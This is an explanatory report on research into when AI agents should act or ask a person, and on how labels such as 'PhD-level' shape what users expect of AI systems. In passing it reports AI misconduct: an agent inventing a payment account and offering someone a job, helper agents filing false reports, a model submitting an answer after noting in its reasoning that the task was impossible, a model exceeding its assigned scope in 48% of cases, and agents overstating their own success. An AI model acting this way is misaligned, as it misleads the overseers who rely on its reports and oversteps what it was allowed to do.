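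More capable models have reduced some of these failures. In early 2025, Claudius invented a payment account and couldn't keep to a pricing policy for a week. By mid-2026, agents were running hundreds of experiments over six days and catching their helpers' false reports. Opus 4.8 also reviewed the literature more thoroughly and wrote better when it could reason at length before acting, though the researchers had improved the scaffold in the meantime.

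Its choice of what to work on hardly improved, as we would expect if models learn least from decisions that nobody can check quickly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with Opus 5 and Fable 5. Both are already behind the best models, so the new results may not reflect what the best models can do either.

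## Deciding when to act and when to ask a person

An agent that works alone for days has to make many decisions that its instructions don't cover. When it lacks a fact, it can look for it, guess, or ask a person. Employers want an agent to ask before it does something important, such as signing a contract, but to make minor choices, such as picking a font, by itself.

Most benchmarks can't measure how well an agent decides when to ask a person, because their instructions supply every fact it needs. Even when a fact is missing, a test that grades only the finished work gives a lucky guess the same score as a well-placed question. Suppose a customer orders a banner "60 by 90" without saying whether the figures are in inches or centimetres. An agent might guess correctly on the test, but a print shop that relied on its guesses would ruin many orders. The data company Scale AI built a benchmark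 to expose this kind of guessing, described in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a question

Suppose an agent is right with probability p, a mistake costs W, and a person's attention costs L. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W. Asking costs L, assuming the person then decides correctly. The agent should therefore escalate when:

(1 − p) × W > L

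This is the same as escalating whenever p is below 1 − L/W.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, where a wrong decision costs $200 and asking a manager costs $10. The threshold for acting is 1 − 10/200, or 95%. If the agent is 97% sure of a decision, it calculates that acting will cost $6 on average (0.03 × $200), so it acts. But if it is right only 85% of the time when it is that sure, acting costs $30 on average, compared with $10 for asking. The agent applied the rule correctly, but it was poorly calibrated, so its estimate of p was too high.

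Too little confidence does less damage than too much in this example. An agent that is right 99% of the time but thinks it is right 90% of the time will spend $10 to ask when acting would have cost $2 on average. A needless question wastes at most $10, while a wrong decision to act can waste up to $190. But the small losses add up, and an agent that asks about every refund saves the manager no work.

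People make mistakes too. If the manager is right with probability q, the threshold falls to q − L/W. If the manager is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 85%, and the agent in the example would gain nothing by asking.

The rule also changes if someone can easily correct the agent afterwards, because mistakes then do less harm. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a method that includes the possibility of later correction in the agent's decision. On a benchmark called ADAPT, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences without any training, while a model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did slightly better than always asking.

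### How models weigh the two costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested how eight language models make this choice. They used five kinds of decision for which they had records of what people did:

- whether a hotel guest will cancel a booking
- whether a lender will approve a loan
- whether readers will call a Wikipedia comment toxic
- which of two films a viewer will prefer
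- whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident

Each model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the researchers also told the model how reliable a simple statistical rule was in that situation, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By comparing situations with different reliability, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

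This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so by this estimate they would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size, since it was higher for the larger Qwen model than for the smaller one, but lower for GPT-5-mini than for the smaller GPT-5-nano.

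In these runs, the models had no information about how serious a mistake would be, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally cause a large change in how often its staff get questions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the reliability figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models' average confidence ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini's average confidence of 80% was close to its accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was up to 38 percentage points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments. These estimates assume that confidence affects escalation in the same way with and without the reliability figure,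 which may not be true.

The models escalated much more often on the self-driving car question, between 68% and 100% of the time. This seems sensible, since people disagree about the answer.

The experiment prompted each model to choose between acting and escalating, but in ordinary work the agent has to think of asking by itself. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 scenarios, found that every model it tested asked less often while carrying out a task than it said was needed when judging proposed actions. An employer therefore can't learn how often an agent will ask from hypothetical cases alone.

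A similar rule can determine when a cheap model should hand its work to a stronger one. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes "Bayesian self-escalation", in which the cheap model updates its estimated chance of success as it writes and hands over when the estimate falls too low. The proposal is mainly theoretical, with a simulation and one small test on 257 programming problems. The cheap model solved 62% of the test problems alone, and handing over 37% of the problems raised the total to 75%. In the simulation, the method depended heavily on calibration. When 30% of the cheap model's failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over less often even though it needed just as much help.

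### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to notice that a task is unclear before it can decide whether a question is worth asking. Scale AI's *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice. It uses 300 tasks from older benchmarks, half in programming and half about finding answers in a database. Experts in these fields introduced three to five gaps into each task. Some facts were missing, as when a task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Other instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", or contradictory, such as a question about schools in northern California that named southern ones.

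The agent could send questions to a simulated colleague, another language model that supplied the missing fact if the question was specific enough and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Most gaps became visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could read the task and explore the database, but only 11% when it could just read the task.

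The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines two percentages:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Asking about everything doesn't earn a good Ask-F1 score. Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent asks five questions, three of which resolve a gap each. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75%, and its Ask-F1 is 67%. If another agent asks 50 questions and resolves four out of five gaps, its recall is higher, at 80%, but its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

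The table gives the results on the database tasks. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
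| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |

The same models passed 67% to 85% of the programming tasks when given all the facts, but only 1% to 9% when they had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about normal programming practice that they fill gaps with common solutions, even when those are wrong for the project.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Gemini asked more than six questions per database task, many of them too broad to help. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

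The low pass rates partly reflect the design of the test. A model had to resolve every gap to pass, so a model with an independent 90% chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass only 66% of the time. Few ordinary assignments contain four serious gaps. The designers also kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking. Trinh and colleagues compared each model with the other models and with its own results on complete instructions, but not with human engineers, who might also miss some of the gaps.

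Newer models do much better. In the original paper, the best model across both kinds of task was GPT-5.5, which passed 29% of the tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 53%. The current leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3, both higher than either of GPT-5.5's figures.

### The best time to ask

A useful answer can come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant financial quarters, not calendar quarters.

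To measure the harm from such delays, they removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. They defined a task's length as the number of steps an agent needs with complete instructions. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of the answer apart from any skill at asking for it.

Some tasks lacked a clear goal, such as what the finished product should be, and others didn't specify an input, such as which data to use. The table covers two benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming. It gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

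| When the agent got the information | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, MCP-Atlas | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 86% | 46% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% | 36% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% | 36% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% | 32% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% | 25% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 33% | 63% |

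Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about goals lose nearly all their value after the first 10% of the work, while answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas results support the conclusion about goals fairly well. Clarifying the goal 10% of the way through raised success by 38 percentage points, but doing so at 30% raised it by only 10. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, clarifying the goal still helped a lot near the end, perhaps because code is easy to rewrite.

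The evidence about inputs is also mixed. Inputs kept much of their value until halfway on SWE-Bench Pro, but had lost most of it by 30% on MCP-Atlas. Each column covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so one or two results can noticeably change a percentage.

Checking the goal before starting is still sensible, because every later step depends on it. But HiL-Bench shows that an agent can't ask all its questions at the start, since many gaps appear only when it looks at the files. A cautious agent would first confirm what the user wants, then ask about the data when it finds a problem.

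Gulati and colleagues also observed what models did when they were free to ask questions. They ran 100 sessions with each of three models in TheAgentCompany's simulated software firm, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, always a single question, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

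GPT-5.2 asked questions in half of its sessions, which the researchers describe as asking too much. Every session lacked some information, so this isn't clearly excessive, although GPT-5.2 sometimes asked several questions in one session and completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude. Gemini's lack of questions is harder to defend. The tasks were also so difficult that knowing the goal from the start raised success only from 12% to 20%, which makes them a poor test of whether the questions came at the right time.

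### One person overseeing many agents

A question also costs more when other agents are waiting for the same person. If answering the refund agent delays other work worth $20, asking costs $30 in total and the agent's threshold falls from 95% to 85%.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent can search records for a missing fact, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. An agent can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

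An agent with other work to do may be right to ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works, but an agent with nothing else to do may be better off searching for the answer first. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

The order in which the person should answer depends on the whole queue. In one example, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its missing fact in the records. Agent B has a less urgent task and only a 10% chance of finding its fact. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. But if agent C joins them with a question that only the person can answer, the person should start with B. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to help C. Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based on each task alone can always give the best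 order.

One proposed method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Its costs were only about 1% lower than those of a policy that planned carefully for each task but ignored the queue, though this difference grew to 12% in simulations with 48 tasks.

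Wang and colleagues also tried the method with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers for a simulated buyer. When the buyer was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method saved 11% compared with ignoring the queue. The saving varied so much across the ten sets of tasks that chance could explain it, although the mathematical model had predicted a similar saving. The method made little or no difference when the buyer was always available. The study assumes that agents never guess and that people's answers are always correct, so it doesn't show how to balance the queue against the risk of a mistake.

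### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records from its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. This suggests the agent could detect some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

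When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. When people interrupted it, the most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical information or a correction. The agent might have prevented some of those interruptions by asking a question first.

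People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong, which can be a good use of attention if they do keep watching.

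Claude itself classified these records, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying conversations. The records also can't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't, because a wrong guess that nobody noticed looks like a success.

### What training can teach and what employers must decide

Trinh and colleagues showed that training can make a model better at noticing gaps and asking about them. They trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus for the share of gaps it had found. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and passed more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, so what it learned was apparently not specific to one field. The evaluation used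 only 30 tasks of each kind.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a smaller Qwen model to apply the escalation rule, using examples that showed how to read the reliability figure, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then made almost perfect decisions, even about films, which hadn't been part of its training. Without the reliability figure, its accuracy fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake cost four times as much as a question. The model was making up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then doing the arithmetic correctly. It hadn't learned to estimate its own chance of being right, which it would need to do at work, where nobody will supply that figure.

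Developers already train their models to ask. Anthropic says it trains Claude to seek clarification when a task is ambiguous, but it calls getting agents to pursue what users really want one of the field's harder unsolved problems. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, much as in Wang and colleagues' model. If nobody replies, OpenAI says, it makes reasonable assumptions about minor matters but waits on important decisions. OpenAI also tested whether its models stay within their assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

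Even a perfectly calibrated model would need its employer to tell it how bad mistakes and interruptions would be. A wrong date does little harm in an internal draft but can be expensive in a contract. Training affects how readily a model asks questions, whether or not that suits the employer. Under the rewards that Trinh and colleagues used, a question was worth asking if it had more than a one-in-four chance of targeting a gap, and the final bonus made questions with even lower odds worthwhile. A manager with 20 agents might want them to be more selective about what they ask.

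Telling a model how bad each outcome is can help it decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong decision was four times as bad as escalating. With this instruction and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%, and the untrained Qwen model's rose from 62% to 79%. The instruction alone barely helped the Qwen model.

An employer can require approval for some actions however confident the agent is, which guards against mistakes the agent has no reason to ask about. Software could block any job offer, or any payment above a set amount, until a manager agrees. Such a rule would have stopped Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, from offering someone work as a security officer. But employers can only write rules for problems they foresee, and few would think to write a rule about the units on a banner. If they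 require approval for too many actions, people may stop reading the requests.

An employer can also check calibration on its own work by having people judge 100 decisions about which the agent was 97% sure. People should do the judging because agents' own reports can overstate their success. If 85 decisions were right, the agent's true accuracy is probably between about 77% and 91%, which is clearly below the 95% threshold in the refund example, so the agent should ask. If 97 were right, the plausible range is about 92% to 99%, and the employer still wouldn't know whether the agent was above the threshold. Confirming that an agent can safely act alone therefore takes far more cases than detecting a badly overconfident one.

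## What labels lead people to expect

Until an employer has tested an agent's decisions on the employer's own work, staff have little to judge the agent by except other people's descriptions. When Sam Altman likened GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert", as the BBC reported, his listeners already knew what else people with PhDs can usually do. A listener who expects a model to have those other abilities too is applying a rule that works well for people, perhaps without noticing.

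### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets in two benchmarks, one of them MMLU. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. They didn't name any model, so a model's reputation couldn't influence participants' estimates.

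Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change them. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it identified the first 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the first answer was right. People evidently generalise in consistent ways. For example, the small model predicted that seeing a wrong answer about chemistry would change someone's estimate for a question about metabolism, but that seeing a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change anyone's estimate for arithmetic.

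People also seem to rank questions by difficulty. According to the predictions, a right answer to an easy question about colours barely raises people's confidence in a hard chemistry answer, but a wrong one is likely to lower it. This reasoning is sensible with a school pupil, but it misled people about Llama 2, a model from 2023. The model correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but couldn't say which was clearly wrong, stabbing a man or taking a son's games away as a punishment. People who had seen the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

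If people generalize from labels as they do from a model's answers, "PhD-level" will make them more confident that the model can do anything they consider easier than PhD-level work. This is an inference, because Vafa and colleagues didn't test labels.

Generalising in this way can make a better model riskier to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the first model will soon use it only for arithmetic, whereas someone who tries the second may decide that it can do all mathematics and end up with more wrong answers.

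To look for this pattern in eight real models, the researchers estimated people's belief, b, that a model would get each question right, and scored it like this:

score = b if the model is right, or α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

They then divided the total by the highest possible total. The weight α is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. For a user who relies on a model's answer only when at least 99% sure it is right, α is 99.

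GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for users who needed to be only 50% sure, but the worst, 0.379, for cautious users. Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392 for cautious users. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is tiny, and the score doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers. By this measure, people would have given the wrong answers from each of the eight models a roughly 60% chance of being right. So the evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users more is weak, but there is better evidence that people can't foresee where any of these models will fail.

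### The same system under different descriptions

A cleaner way to study the effect of a description is to change it and keep the system the same. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues did this in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020). Chatbots were not yet good enough, so the researchers hired customer-support workers to pretend to be one. In the main experiment, 140 people planned a trip with the "bot". The researchers told most of them that it was modelled on either a trained professional travel assistant, a shrewd travel executive, an inexperienced teenager or a toddler. The workers didn't know which description each person had seen. In a separate experiment, 80 other people read a description and said how willing they would be to try the system.

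| Average rating out of 5 | Less competent role | More competent role |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to try it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |
| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Describing a system as having a competent-sounding role attracted people but left them less satisfied. Khadpe and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a system by how far it differs from what they expected. People who were told the system was like a professional or an executive weren't let down on average, since their usability ratings also rose, but they were less pleasantly surprised than those who were told it was like a toddler.

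People who got no description expected almost as much (2.99) as those whose description suggested a competent system. A grand label may therefore add little to people's expectations of an AI system, while a modest one can lower them a lot. When the researchers tried five roles of increasing competence, with about 20 people each, only "toddler" clearly differed from the rest in how willing people were to keep using the system.

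Companies rarely choose modest labels for AI products. *Imposing AI*, a 2025 study of how companies push AI features on users, lists product names such as Copilot, Analyst and Assistant, which remind people of roles they know from work. The study adds that such names prepare users for failure, because a human assistant needs a proper briefing. A user who gets a bad result may then blame their own instructions and expect just as much from the product next time.

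In a newer experiment, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*) showed each of 162 people a page introducing a GPT or Claude model. The page gave the model's name, its release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, with the reasoning and creativity scores based on the model's positions on a public leaderboard. For a third of the participants, the page described a better model than the one they would use, so some used GPT-3.5 thinking it was GPT-5. For another third, the page described a worse model.

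Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering page rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had seen the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. Both groups then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms. The two groups' opinions moved closer together but still differed.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no detectable effect. The study could have missed a small effect, because GPT-5 did the grading and agreed only modestly with human graders, about as well as they agreed with each other. Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but the quality of their work did not. Some of that link comes from asking similar questions twice, since someone who has just said that a model fell short will probably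 give it a lower rating an hour later.

The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people who thought they had a better model sent more and shorter messages, and their answers were about twice as close to the model's wording. Copying the model is harmless when the result is a joke, but it would be more dangerous with a legal document, where someone has to catch the model's mistakes.

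In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, people with low expectations gave the higher final ratings, but in Morabito and colleagues', people with high expectations still did. The difference may be due to how far the systems exceeded low expectations. A system described as a "toddler" that books flights as well as a professional exceeds them by a wide margin, whereas a model one or two generations better than its description does so by less, perhaps too little to make up for the lower starting point. Neither study measured whether a flattering description leads people to hand over work that the system can't do, which matters most to an employer.

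### Labels that name an expert

Nobody appears to have run an experiment comparing people told that a model is "PhD-level" with people given a plainer description of the same model. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) varied a similar label, "superhuman", but its ratings seem to come from simulated users, so they are weak evidence of how real users would respond.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) is the closest large study, and it is about a job title. In it, 1,502 American adults read conversations in which someone gets health advice, including one about eating eggs with high cholesterol and another about whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The advice was worded the same for everyone, but a third of the participants read that it came from a licensed human nurse, a third from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and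 a third from ChatGPT.

On a five-point scale, people rated the credibility of advice from a human nurse at 3.53, from an AI nurse at 3.13 and from ChatGPT at 3.21. The difference between the two AI sources could easily be due to chance, so calling the AI a nurse and mentioning medical training did not detectably raise its credibility overall. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that matched common sense scored 3.46, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12.

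This is limited evidence against the idea that any professional title makes people trust an AI system more. ChatGPT was already famous, and participants may have assumed that it knew plenty of medicine. Each person also saw only one source, whereas a patient browsing an app store might have to choose between a chatbot and an "AI nurse". The title did affect some people. The more participants distrusted doctors and relied on their own judgement about health, the more competent they thought the AI nurse was, though the correlation was weak (0.18). Landrum and colleagues found no such pattern for ChatGPT.

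Limited evidence suggests that labels change what people say about a system more than what they do with its advice. In an experiment on conspiracy theories, covered in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, an AI weakened people's beliefs about equally whether researchers introduced it as an AI or as an expert. Of the people told it was an expert, 45% later described it as human. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested the opposite kind of label, a warning that a chatbot tends to flatter its users. The warning slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but barely changed how much its advice swayed them.

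People may also believe favorable descriptions of an AI more readily than unfavorable ones. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) describes a study in which all participants used the same chatbot. Those told it was benevolent found it more trustworthy and effective than the others did, but only 24% of those told it was trying to manipulate them said they noticed any malice.

A chatbot's own text can make it seem like an expert. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed "thinking" that made it look knowledgeable before it replied. Some participants said this made them willing to follow its suggestions, while several had expected more sophisticated advice than they got.

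### Reading the answers

A wrong expectation would do little harm if users could spot a model's mistakes as they read. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. In the experiments, 301 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, along with its explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its answer and which users don't normally see.

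In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the exam questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

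People also overestimated the models' accuracy on those questions. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half of them right, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard selection. The selection doesn't as easily explain why people failed to tell good answers from bad ones. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, people similarly couldn't tell which of the suggested conditions to keep.

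People who can't judge individual answers have to rely on their general impression of the model, which comes partly from labels. Stating the model's confidence in each answer may help them more than a more accurate label would. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people were noticeably better at judging the answers. The phrases didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves, since someone can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

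### What months of use correct

Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the subject and used a model for less than an hour. Even professionals who use AI in their own field every day may not form a more accurate view, although they should be able to. The best-known evidence for this is METR's trial with experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

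Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in the first half of 2025. They recorded how long each task took, and at the end of the study they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

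| | Time needed with AI, compared with working without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed about 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, but the developers' belief that AI had sped them up falls outside that range. After using AI throughout the study, they had corrected only 4 percentage points of their forecast's 43-point error.

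The mistake is understandable. Each developer did about 15 tasks and did each one only once, so nobody could compare how long the same task took with and without AI. Because some tasks took minutes and others hours, a 19% difference was easy to miss. Waiting for a program to write code may also feel quicker than writing it. Measuring the difference requires comparing many tasks, which few workplaces do.

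The trial shows only that a wrong expectation can remain almost unchanged after experience with the tools. It didn't test the effect of labels, because Becker and colleagues didn't tell the developers that the tools were expert-level. The developers' forecasts could have come from earlier use, colleagues or the news.

METR's original study is also out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. In August 2025 METR began a follow-up with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no change.

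METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because AI had become so popular. Many developers refused to join a study that would make them do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, also put people off. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. The experiment therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and the true time saving is probably larger.

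With the experiment compromised, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, about a quarter of them software engineers. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of three, but nobody would have bothered to build it without AI.

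Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time, a much larger reduction than either estimate from the follow-up. Some of that difference is real, since the survey came later and included people too keen on AI to join an experiment, but some is probably exaggeration. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

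### One mistake, and old mistakes

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in that survey. They are especially familiar with how far developers in the 2025 study misjudged their speed, so they may have corrected for the same error in themselves. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but says its staff may instead be giving the old result too much weight and underestimating tools that have improved a great deal since.

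A single error can lead to low expectations. In Vafa and colleagues' data, seeing a wrong answer had a 46% predicted probability of changing people's beliefs about another question, compared with 32% for seeing a right answer. A person who can't do something simple almost certainly can't do something hard, so one silly mistake seems to reveal more than many good answers.

In a famous mistake, OpenAI's GPT-4o confidently answered two when asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". The correct answer is three. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026) still gives this example in its opening lines, although the model dates from 2024. An adult who couldn't count three letters would be unlikely to hold a doctorate. But a language model receives text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes counting letters awkward for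 reasons that have little to do with chemistry or law. Dismissing all of a model's work because of "strawberry" is the same mistake as trusting all of it because of "PhD-level", since both assume that the model's abilities are as closely related as a person's.

Still, a simple error can be a fair reason for caution. If an agent puts a wrong date in one invoice, a manager has good reason to check the dates in the others, because the error is in the work the manager wants done. The error is much weaker evidence about whether the agent could write a marketing plan.

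Who corrects an error also affects trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a friendly chatbot gave people false information. Some of them later saw the chatbot correct itself, while others got the correction from a web page or a human expert. People who saw the chatbot correct itself tended to take this as a sign of honesty. Several of the others described a lasting loss of trust, and one decided that the chatbot had been friendly only to cover up its lies. The study had only about 100 participants and tested a social chatbot, so its findings may not apply to office work.

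Failure rates go out of date faster for AI than for people. People's abilities change slowly, so an employer who tried an employee's work a year ago still has a fair idea of it. But scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen so fast that a design studio that tried an agent in October 2025 and gave up would be relying on an outdated failure rate. The studio could run a new trial on a few of its own projects at little cost, but an "expert-level" label on the latest model wouldn't help it choose which ones.

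### Legal limits on credential claims

The law restricts some of these labels, mostly where a false one could lead someone to rely on bad medical or legal advice. California already banned falsely implying that one holds a health-care licence, and AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. It covers advertising and the system's output to users, and forbids any wording that implies a licensed human is providing care when an AI system is. The boards that license health workers can act against violations.

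Landrum and colleagues' results support AB 489's rule about human carers, since people found the same advice more credible when they thought a licensed nurse had written it. The results give less reason to worry about a title like "AI nurse", which people trusted no more than ChatGPT, except perhaps those who distrust doctors. AB 489 stops a company from presenting a chatbot as a licensed doctor but lets it use the term "health chatbot", regardless of how good the chatbot's advice is. It is less clear whether "doctor-level" implies a licence.

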